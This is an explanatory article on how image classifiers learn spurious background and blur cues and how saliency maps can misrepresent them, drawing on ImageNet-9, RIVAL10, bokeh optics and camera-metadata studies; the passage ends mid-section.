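# Spurious saliency in image classifiers: background and blur cues, and how saliency maps mislead about them

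## What spurious cues, bokeh and saliency maps are

An image classifier is a model that scores an image against a fixed set of labels, or classes, such as "beetle", "sea lion" and "truck". The label with the highest score is its answer. A classifier can give the right answer without using the object that the label names. For example, photographers get close to insects because they are small, and stand back from birds and use a long lens because they fly off. Both habits leave the background out of focus, and Day (2014), in *Backyards + Birds = Pretty Pictures*, tells beginners to expect this. Photographs of trucks or kitchens are more often sharp from front to back. Background blur therefore carries some information about the label, which a model can use even if it can't tell the objects themselves apart.

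To check whether a classifier depends on a spurious cue, developers usually look at a saliency map, which colours each region of an image by how much it supposedly matters to the model's output. These maps can miss a cue the model depends on, or highlight something that doesn't affect its output.

### How a classifier picks up a cue

To train a classifier, developers run labelled images through a network of adjustable numbers (its weights) and compute an error for each image. The usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is near zero when the model was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure refers to the object in the image. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues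 (2026) write in *Invisible Shortcuts* that models exploit a predictive cue whether or not it fits the intended task, because the objective is only to minimise error.

Suppose a training set holds equal numbers of beetle and truck photographs, and the background is blurred in 80% of the beetle photographs but only 20% of the truck photographs. A model that could detect only blur would do best by giving "beetle" a probability of 0.8 when the background is blurred and 0.2 when it is sharp. Its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.50, compared with 0.69 if it always gave each label a probability of 0.5. Because training reduces this loss, it pushes the model's weights towards detecting blur.

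The cue is still useful when the model can also detect shape, as long as shape leaves some doubt. Suppose the outline in a murky photograph favours "beetle" by 3 to 1, and a soft background favours "beetle" by another 4 to 1. If shape and softness are independent within each class, the odds multiply to 12 to 1, and the model's confidence rises from 75% to 92%. But if a truck is photographed with a soft background and its outline favours "truck" by 3 to 1, the background still favours "beetle" by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for "beetle", so the classifier gets wrong a picture it would have got right from the outline alone.

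A classifier may give weight to blur even when shape alone would always identify the object, because training tends to favour simple signals. Stojnić and colleagues argue that traces the camera leaves in the pixels are simpler than high-level concepts, and that optimisation is therefore biased towards them. They also found correlations in real data that could become such cues. Among some 40 million captioned web images that still carried their camera metadata, pictures of weddings differ from pictures of eyewear in aperture, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

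### Spurious cues, core features and shortcuts

A spurious cue is something in an image that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A core feature is a visual property of the object the label names, such as a sea lion's flippers. Despite the word "spurious", the correlation is usually real. Sea lions, for example, do spend time near water. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) explain that this association helps a model recognise a sea lion in its usual surroundings but does harm when the surroundings are unusual. The label still applies to a sea lion on a road, so a model that relies on water can get it wrong.

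Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, so someone has to decide. A classifier that relies on water may never cause problems for a ranger who counts sea lions with a fixed camera on one beach. Background blur would be a core feature for a program that separates wide-aperture portraits from ordinary snapshots.

Researchers who need to label thousands of images use a convention to decide which cues count as core. Fatima and colleagues count everything inside the box drawn around the object as core and everything outside it as background, which is quick but also counts any scenery inside the box as core. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) instead asked crowd workers whether a visual pattern belonged to the main object, to a separate object or to the background, and treated the last two answers as spurious. Both conventions sort cues by where they are in the picture, which works well enough for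 water and grass but less well for blur, because blur is a way of rendering a region rather than something in it.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue, so it works on the training data but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. The standard account is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which demonstrates this with a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted the label.

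At least three rules would have solved the original task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three score well on pictures made in the same way as the training set, so accuracy on those pictures can't distinguish them. The training data also didn't show which rule the network's makers intended. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations about it.

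The same thing happens with photographs and scans. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach because they relied on grass, and *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that a mismatched background can lead a model to misclassify the object in front of it. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" somewhat more broadly than the definition above, to include rules that rely on one true property of the object and neglect the others. For example, a rule based on skin texture labels a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

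### Bokeh

Bokeh is the soft blur of the out-of-focus parts of a photograph, usually the background. The word comes from the Japanese for blur, and *Photo Techniques* magazine brought it into English in 1997, according to *Understanding Bokeh*, a guide from the camera retailer B&H. Photographers often use it for the aesthetic quality of the blur, while computer vision researchers mostly mean the blur itself.

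Bokeh arises because a lens can focus sharply at only one distance. Light from a point at that distance meets at a point on the camera's sensor. Light from a point further away meets in front of the sensor and spreads out again before reaching it, forming a small disc called the circle of confusion. Discs from neighbouring points overlap, blurring fine detail. A wider aperture (the opening through which light enters) broadens the cone of light and so enlarges the disc.

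For an idealised thin lens, *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (2025) gives the diameter of the disc as

d = f² / (N × (S₁ − f)) × |S₂ − S₁| / S₂

where f is the focal length of the lens, S₁ the distance at which it is focused and S₂ the distance of the point in question. N is the f-number, the focal length divided by the diameter of the aperture, so a small f-number means a wide opening. To get from millimetres on the sensor to pixels in the image, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBokeh*, multiply by the image width in pixels and divide by the sensor width.

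*Rendering Natural Camera Bokeh Effect with Deep Learning* (Ignatov, Patel and Timofte, 2020) provides realistic camera settings. Its dataset contains thousands of scenes, each photographed twice with a 50 mm lens on a Canon 7D, once at f/1.8 for strong blur and once at f/16 for a sharp picture. If that lens is focused on a beetle 1 metre away, with a hedge 5 metres from the lens, the formula at f/1.8 gives 2500 / (1.8 × 950) × 4000 / 5000, or 1.17 mm. The sensor is about 22.2 mm wide, so each point of the hedge becomes a disc roughly a twentieth of the picture's width. That is almost 12 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, the size many classifiers take. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

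| Lens and f-number | Subject at | Background at | Disc on the sensor | Disc in a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm, f/1.8 | 1 m | 5 m | 1.17 mm | 11.8 pixels |
| 50 mm, f/16 | 1 m | 5 m | 0.13 mm | 1.3 pixels |
| 50 mm, f/1.8 | 3 m | 7 m | 0.27 mm | 2.7 pixels |
| 300 mm, f/5.6 | 5 m | 15 m | 2.28 mm | 23.0 pixels |

A 12-pixel disc removes leaves and twigs and keeps only broad patches of colour, while a 1.3-pixel disc is barely noticeable. Closing the aperture from f/1.8 to f/16 shrinks the disc about ninefold. Stepping back from 1 metre to 3, with the hedge still 4 metres behind the beetle, shrinks it more than fourfold, because the subject's distance affects both fractions in the formula. This supports National Geographic's advice that closeness to the subject matters a lot and the f-number somewhat less than photographers generally learn.

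The last row is the bird photographer's case. Day suggests starting with a zoom lens that reaches 200 or 300 mm. Because the formula squares the focal length, such a lens gives a very soft background from 5 metres away, even at a moderate aperture. Some of the softness is also deliberate. All About Birds' *Bird Photography* recommends opening the aperture to blur a background that is too busy. Ignatov and colleagues point out that phone cameras have apertures too small to produce the effect optically and can only imitate it in software. Background blur thus depends on the subject, the equipment and the photographer's taste, and only the subject is related to the label.

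### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel or region of an image, that estimates how much each part of the image matters for one output of a model. The same photograph therefore has one map for "sea lion" and another for "goldfish". Software usually draws the map as a heat map over the photograph. The procedure that computes the map from a model and an image is called an attribution method. There are many attribution methods, and they often produce different maps for the same output.

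Saliency maps are popular because they seem to show the rule behind a classifier's answer, which an accuracy figure can't. If the map for "sea lion" highlights the waves but not the animal, a developer has reason to suspect a shortcut. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and show heat maps from one attribution method, Grad-CAM, to help the reader see what a classifier called ConvNeXt-Base was relying on. The classifier labelled a goldfish correctly when the pasted object was 112 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, but labelled it "sea lion" when the object shrank to 84 pixels.

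Vision scientists also use "saliency map" to mean a map of where people look. They make these gaze maps by tracking volunteers' eyes as they view each picture for a few seconds, or by using a program to predict where people will look. A gaze map depends only on the viewers and the picture, whereas a saliency map in the attribution sense should change with the classifier. The two can differ completely and both be correct, for example when a classifier relies on a blurred corner that no one looks at. An attribution map isn't necessarily correct just because it highlights the animal, where a person would also look.

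### Whether the model uses the cue, and whether the map shows it

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen examined the performances in 1904 and correctly concluded that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied, one at a time, who asked the question, whether that person knew the answer, and whether Hans could see them. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

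Pfungst's method was intervention, changing one thing and measuring how the answer changed. A researcher can test whether a classifier uses background blur as a cue in the same way, by sharpening the background behind a beetle, leaving the beetle unchanged, and measuring how far the score for "beetle" drops. A saliency map can fail to show a cue the model uses, or highlight one it doesn't use.

| | The map highlights the cue | The map does not highlight the cue |
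|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the cue** | Correct detection | Miss |
| **The model does not rely on the cue** | False alarm | Correct blank |

In a miss, the map highlights only the beetle, but the score for "beetle" drops sharply when the background is sharp. A developer who trusted that map would release a classifier that fails on beetles photographed with a phone, because phone photographs usually have sharp backgrounds. In a false alarm, the map highlights the hedge, but changing the hedge hardly affects the score. A developer who trusted this map would waste effort, for example by collecting new photographs to fix a dependence that the model never had.

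Real cases don't fit neatly into these four boxes. A model can rely on a cue only slightly, or only for some images, and a map can highlight a region faintly, so anyone counting misses and false alarms must first choose thresholds for both reliance and highlighting. The larger difficulty is that a map shows whether a cue is highlighted but not whether the model relies on it, so a miss looks the same as a correct blank, and a false alarm looks the same as a correct detection. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene on the image or the network, or train a model on images to which they have added a cue and check by experiment that the model depends on it.

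## How much classifiers rely on the background

Researchers measure how much a classifier depends on the background by editing images and counting how many predictions change. They paste objects onto other backgrounds, add noise to one part of the image, or mask nearly all of it. Each edit also has side effects, and subtracting them changes some of the best-known estimates.

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers have trained many standard classifiers on it, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers often use for comparison.

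### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao et al.) introduced ImageNet-9, the best-known test of how much classifiers rely on the background. The dataset merges 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and includes only photographs with exactly one bounding box marking the object.

They removed each object completely by cutting out its whole bounding box and filling the hole with black or with strips copied from the surrounding scenery. They isolated objects from the scenery by tracing their outlines with a program called GrabCut, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They could then paste the cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. The table shows how accurately a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes classified each version. Guessing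 would score 11%.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | always from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
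| Only-BG-T | covered with strips of background | unchanged | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the background-only pictures, to find out how much information the scenery carries. These networks classified 42% to 49% of ordinary photographs correctly, depending on how the researchers had filled the hole left by the object. Some of this accuracy came from the hole, because its size indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of background-only pictures correctly.

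Those results show that backgrounds can predict the label, but not that a classifier trained on whole photographs relies on them. To measure that, Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For the nine-class ResNet-50 in the table, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points. For a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. Both sets of pictures contain pasted objects, with the same rough edges and traces of old scenery, so these flaws mostly cancel out. Without this control, the two networks would have looked about equally dependent on backgrounds, because accuracy fell by 20.7 points for the nine-class network and 19.9 for the 1,000-class one between untouched photographs and random backgrounds. But the 1,000-class network had already lost 13.9 of those 19.9 points when the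 object moved to another background of its own class.

Across all the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes and 6 to 14 after training on all of ImageNet. They could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images barely changed it. The gap also doesn't show which feature of the background matters, because a background from the same class brings that class's usual blur as well as its usual scenery.

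The most quoted figure from this work, 87.5%, is the share of objects for which Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background in their collection that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case found by searching, and the error rate on random backgrounds was far lower. Some individual backgrounds were still very effective. One, taken from an insect photograph, made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

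On ordinary photographs, the background helped much more often than it hurt. A network trained on the smaller set of ImageNet-9 photographs classified about 35% of the test images correctly as they were but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. The original background caused it to misclassify an object that it otherwise recognised in only 3% of cases. The 35% probably overstates how often the background helped, because it includes errors caused by pasting the object into a new image. The same network's accuracy fell 12 percentage points when objects were moved to other backgrounds of the same class.

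### Context as evidence

One could argue that a classifier should use the background, because context is often good evidence. Xiao and colleagues partly agree, noting that people use context too and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted. A classifier with a 14-point gap loses no accuracy where fish always appear in water, but it could lose the full 14 points where backgrounds are random.

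Xiao and colleagues' experiments also suggest how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the background. When they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose from 54% to 72%, and its background gap almost disappeared. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86% to 73%, but most of that loss came from training on cut-and-paste pictures. A network trained on pasted objects with backgrounds of the right class reached only 75% on ordinary photographs, so making the background uninformative accounted for only about two points of the loss.

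### Noise on the object or on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to trace the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck, and called the collection RIVAL10. They then added random noise to either the object's pixels or the background's pixels, without pasting anything or changing the rest of the picture. They used seven noise strengths and ten random draws for each test image, for a total of about 350,000 trials for each type of model.

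If noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does, the classifier is more sensitive to the object. The raw difference is hard to compare between classifiers, though, because one that tolerates noise well has little accuracy to lose in either case. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided the difference by the largest value it could have taken:

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

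Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The result ranges from −1, where only the background matters, to 1, where only the object does. A classifier that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object averages 70%, so the formula gives 0.20 / (2 × 0.30) = 0.33. A more robust classifier that scores 95% and 85% has half the raw difference but a higher relative sensitivity, 0.10 / (2 × 0.10) = 0.5.

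ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest values. Adversarial training means training a network on images with tiny alterations designed to fool it, so that such alterations stop working. These networks depended less on the object than ordinary ResNets did, and the strength of the alterations used in training made little difference. This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easy to fool in this way.

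The class also mattered a great deal, and for photographs of ships and birds, noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the object across several kinds of classifier. Models trained to match images with captions, or to match two views of one image, tended to be less sensitive to the object than models trained on class labels.

Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM saliency maps for the same classifiers and measured how much the highlighted area overlapped the traced object. The average overlap was similar across models whose measured sensitivity differed widely. It was high even for the adversarially trained ResNets, so a developer comparing classifiers by their maps would not have noticed how much these ResNets depended on the background. The maps did help to suggest particular cues. The images with the least saliency on the object included ships with the water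 highlighted and birds with twigs and feeders highlighted.

Adding noise to the background leaves the object in place and creates no pasted edges, but the result doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. A classifier may go wrong because the noise itself disrupts it, even if it never used the background. This explanation is less likely for the adversarially trained ResNets, because they were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the background plain grey. Noise of equal strength per pixel also disturbs a large region more than a small one, but the results were nearly the same when the researchers fixed the total amount of noise instead.

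The measure is also only relative. A value near zero means that noise did about equal damage in the foreground and the background, whether that damage was large or small. It doesn't measure how many correct answers depend on the background, which the background gap estimates more directly.

### Confidence from a few pixels

Masking can extend well beyond the background. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a classifier confident. They started with the whole image and repeatedly masked the pixels whose loss affected confidence least, stopping before confidence fell below a threshold. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier is highly confident in a class based on pixels that mean nothing to a person.

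CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny images in ten classes. A ResNet18 trained on complete CIFAR-10 images scored 95.2% on complete test images and 94.8% when only 5% of each image's pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were kept. Four people averaged 19% on the reduced images, whereas people classify about 94% of the complete images correctly.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 classifier needed on average only about 9% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels lay near the image's border, outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table around it; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were patches of sky.

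This shows that the pixels are enough for a confident answer, but not that the classifier depends on them when it sees the whole picture. If someone removed the bamboo, it might give the same answer from the panda's face. The pixels that the search finds are also partly specific to the network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way, classified only 26% of the first one's remnants correctly. The result also depends on the search procedure. On CIFAR-10, two procedures picked pixels in different places, and one cluster along the bottom edge came from how the program broke ties.

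Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are nevertheless real properties of the data. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these did almost as well on selected pixels from new CIFAR-10 images as ordinary networks do on full images. But the arrangement of the pixels could also explain this result by revealing the label, because a trained classifier chose which pixels to keep and its choice depended on the class it had predicted. Random 5% selections don't reveal the label this way, and networks trained on them reached only 50 to 54% accuracy.

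### Shape, texture and colour

A classifier that relies only on the object can still use the wrong property of it. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and classifiers on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and recorded whether the answer matched the shape or the texture. People mostly went by shape, while convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) mostly went by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

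In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found several problems with the experiment. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. It also contained colours and pieces of outline. Participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

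Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept. They smoothed the image to weaken texture, removed colour, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them to break up shape. A 3×3 shuffle mainly breaks the overall outline, while a 6×6 shuffle also breaks up smaller parts.

| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
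|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP transformer | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

The older ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost most of it when small parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Better training reduced this dependence. A transformer, a network that compares patches across the whole image, matched people most closely. It was trained with CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

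The table does not compare texture and shape on equal terms, because the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. The results are good evidence that the 2019 conclusion was too general, but weaker evidence of exactly how much classifiers rely on each property. The balance also depends on the kind of image. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

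### Whether newer models depend on it less

Newer image classifiers still depend on the background. More accurate ones generally depend on it less, but training on far more images has not reliably removed this dependence.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which covers 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used a program, under human supervision, to fill in the scenery behind them. Six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing the scenery and keeping the object lowered models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points.

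The researchers then pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds. To measure how related two classes are, they compared the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise each class. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least. The decline appeared in all 35 models, including CLIP, and remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for visible seams. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings, had the opposite effect.

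Bersch and colleagues partly traced how the background leads to errors in one transformer. In some errors, many image patches supported the correct object, but the network's final summary did not. They used a rule that chooses again between the network's top two answers based on the patch evidence. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images they had used to set the rule.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. A program that fills in missing scenery may have learned what usually goes there, and so may put hints of the object back. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs for this reason, citing one that fills a hole in a flower with an insect. Pasting also already lowers accuracy on the most related backgrounds, so the fall from that level does not measure the drop from an untouched photograph.

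How much classifiers rely on the background depends heavily on object size. Fatima and colleagues placed objects, at three sizes, in the centre of either the object's own repainted background or a random one. Each cell shows accuracy on the object's own background, then on a random one.

| Share of the picture | ConvNeXt-Base | ResNet-50 | Transformer with CLIP pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% → 67.4% | 72.4% → 55.9% | 71.3% → 46.4% |
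| 9/64 | 74.4% → 50.8% | 62.2% → 23.4% | 63.7% → 28.6% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% → 20.2% | 45.8% → 11.8% | 44.8% → 7.2% |

ConvNeXt-Base, the strongest of the three, lost 12 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and 39 when it filled a sixteenth. Objects in ImageNet fill about half of the picture on average, so a test on typical photographs can understate how much a classifier relies on the background when objects are small or distant. Some of the loss may come from the pasting itself, because Fatima and colleagues moved whole boxes, which blend in better with their own background than with a random one. The boxes also carried some of the original scenery with them, which may have reduced the loss. When the researchers pasted outlines instead, ConvNeXt-Base's loss at the largest size doubled to 25 points, though many of the outlines were inaccurate.

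Li (2026) controlled more strictly for the effects of pasting in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Li used one group of classifiers to find the most difficult pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the difficult one. Aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea caused the largest losses.

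Li's results support the view that better classifiers depend less on the background. The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet lost the most. Classifiers trained on ImageNet alone lost 7.2 points on average, compared with 4.6 for those trained on additional data, though only five were in the second group.

Other results suggest that more pre-training doesn't always help. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that transformers built on DINOv2, which is pre-trained on a large set of unlabeled images, had larger background gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. A model that finds the object and masks everything else before classifying it had the smallest gap, 2.4 points.

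The ImageNet-9 figures for image encoders trained on captions suggest only partial progress. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares a new training method for such encoders with two established ones, SigLIP and InfoNCE. With a simple classifier trained on top of each encoder, the background gaps were 11.3 points for the new method, 11.1 for SigLIP and 12.1 for InfoNCE. A ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet-9 had a gap of 20.2 points, but their ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0. These classifiers differed in their training and sets of possible answers, so the figures don't form a clean trend over time.

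Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, differ in whether the background helps them. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background lowered InternVL's accuracy at naming objects from 91% to 76% but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%. LLaVA's improvement suggests that the background had been interfering with its object recognition.

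In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), researchers replaced an object in each picture with another and asked six models whether the original object was there. The right answer was always no, but the models answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The scenery may have suggested the missing object, but a general tendency to answer yes would produce the same result. All six were open models, including LLaVA-1.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, so these figures don't show how the strongest commercial systems of late 2026 would do.

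## Background blur and camera settings as cues

Experiments that swap backgrounds change the blur along with the scenery, so they can't show how much a classifier relies on blur alone. The evidence on blur comes instead from statistics on camera settings, tests of what networks record about the camera, searches for blur detectors inside networks, and an experiment that added realistic blur to labelled photographs.

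### Camera settings and subject matter

Digital cameras usually record their settings in the image file as Exif metadata. Stojnić and colleagues studied web images from LAION, a very large collection. LAION has captions rather than class labels, so they used a program to group similar captions into 6,238 topics and treated the topics as labels. They found a difference in aperture between wedding and eyewear photographs, and also found that football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

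They picked these pairs as examples because the difference was clear, so most pairs of topics probably differ less. To measure the association across all topics at once, they used Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (n × (m − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, and m is the number of topics or the number of camera settings, whichever is smaller. χ² compares how many images have each combination of topic and setting with how many would be expected if the two were unrelated. For each combination, the difference between the actual and expected counts is squared and divided by the expected count, and χ² is the sum of the results. V is 0 if the topic carries no information about the setting, and can reach 1 only if one completely determines the other.

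A dataset might contain 100 beetle photographs, 80 of them with a blurred background, and 100 truck photographs, 20 of them with a blurred background. If blur and label were unrelated, we would expect 50 photographs for each combination of label and blur. Each actual count differs from that by 30, so χ² is 4 × 30² / 50 = 72, and Cramér's V is √(72 / 200) = 0.6.

In a random sample of 6.4 million of the LAION images, V was 0.255, well below the beetle example but far from zero. Each "setting" in the calculation was a combination of camera manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light), so any of the four, not necessarily aperture, could account for most of the association.

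Aperture is also only a rough guide to blur, which depends heavily on the distance to the subject. Since photographers get close to small things, blur could be more closely tied to subject matter than aperture is, but it could also be less closely tied. Stojnić and colleagues did not measure blur.

### What encoders record about the camera

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use to classify the image or find similar ones. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the representations of 47 encoders contain information about the camera. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict each camera setting from the representation. They used 356,459 photographs from Flickr, and no photographer's work was in both the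 training and test sets.

An encoder that recognises a bird could predict that the photographer used a long lens. To rule this out, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each photograph, leaving only a thin frame so that the encoders could not recognise the content. The linear classifiers still did better than chance. Random guessing among nine camera manufacturers would be right 11% of the time, but the classifiers were more than 20% accurate with every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30% accurate with some.

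Aperture leaves a fainter trace. There were 17 possible f-numbers, from f/1.8 to f/11, so guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. Stojnić and colleagues, who used the same test in 2026, report 11.9% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about twice the chance rate.

Accuracy was higher when Ramos and colleagues masked less of the picture. They take this as a sign that camera settings correlate with content, which would fit the LAION statistics. But a larger visible area contains more direct traces of the settings, including any background blur, and this could also explain the higher accuracy.

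Predicting the aperture does not necessarily involve blur either. Encoders also did well on ImageNet-ES, which other researchers made by rephotographing ImageNet pictures at different apertures, shutter speeds and ISO values. A photograph of a flat picture has no distant background to blur, so the classifiers probably relied on brightness or noise.

### Whether the traces affect recognition

A representation can contain a trace that never affects the predicted class, so Ramos and colleagues ran what the follow-up work calls a distraction test. They classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar representations and using their labels. In one version, training images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image, and images of every other class had different compression. In the other version, images of the correct class had different compression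 from the test image, and images of every other class had the same compression. If the representation ignored compression, accuracy would be the same in both versions.

Many encoders showed a gap. The gaps were largest for encoders trained on captions, followed by some supervised networks, mainly of the ConvNeXt family. They were smallest for self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Sharpening is the closest of these to blur, but the researchers sharpened the whole picture, which largely preserved the contrast between a crisp object and a soft background.

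The test is deliberately extreme because it uses a different training set for each test image. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when they processed every image the same way, which suggests that processing traces reduce accuracy mainly when they correlate with the label.

PairCams, a collection made to study camera traces, contains photographs of 730 objects and scenes, each taken from the same angle with a smartphone and an older digital camera. The task was to find a photograph's partner among many others. All the encoders did better when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera than when they came from the same type as the query. One encoder that was almost perfect in the easier version fell below 85% in the harder one. Phones and older cameras differ in noise, colour and sharpening as well as depth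 of field, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

### Strengthening the correlation on purpose

These tests left open why encoders record such traces. Stojnić and colleagues suspected shortcut learning, and tested this by varying how closely image processing matched the label. They defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image with either its class's setting or a randomly chosen one. The mix ranged from all random settings, which carried no information about the class, to all class settings.

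A ResNet-50 trained on these images became more sensitive to compression in the distraction test as the correlation grew stronger. Its accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed the same way as the training set, which is good evidence of a shortcut. Aperture also became easier to predict from the network's representation, though the researchers had changed only the compression. They conclude that the network had learned to preserve fine pixel-level traces in general.

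In every version of the network, a linear classifier could predict the compression well from the output of the second of five blocks. This information faded in the deepest blocks of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept getting stronger in one trained on strongly correlated images.

The natural correlation in ImageNet is much weaker than the strong ones in this experiment. For JPEG settings, V is 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class version and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Part of this may be due to chance, since with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million images, V would be about 0.03 even if class and JPEG settings were unrelated. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were still consistently more sensitive to metadata, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but the two groups of networks were also trained somewhat differently.

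An experiment with LAION bears more directly on blur, because it concerns camera settings and leaves the photographs unaltered. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million images. The first was the random sample with a V of 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. They then trained networks from scratch on each set to match images with captions.

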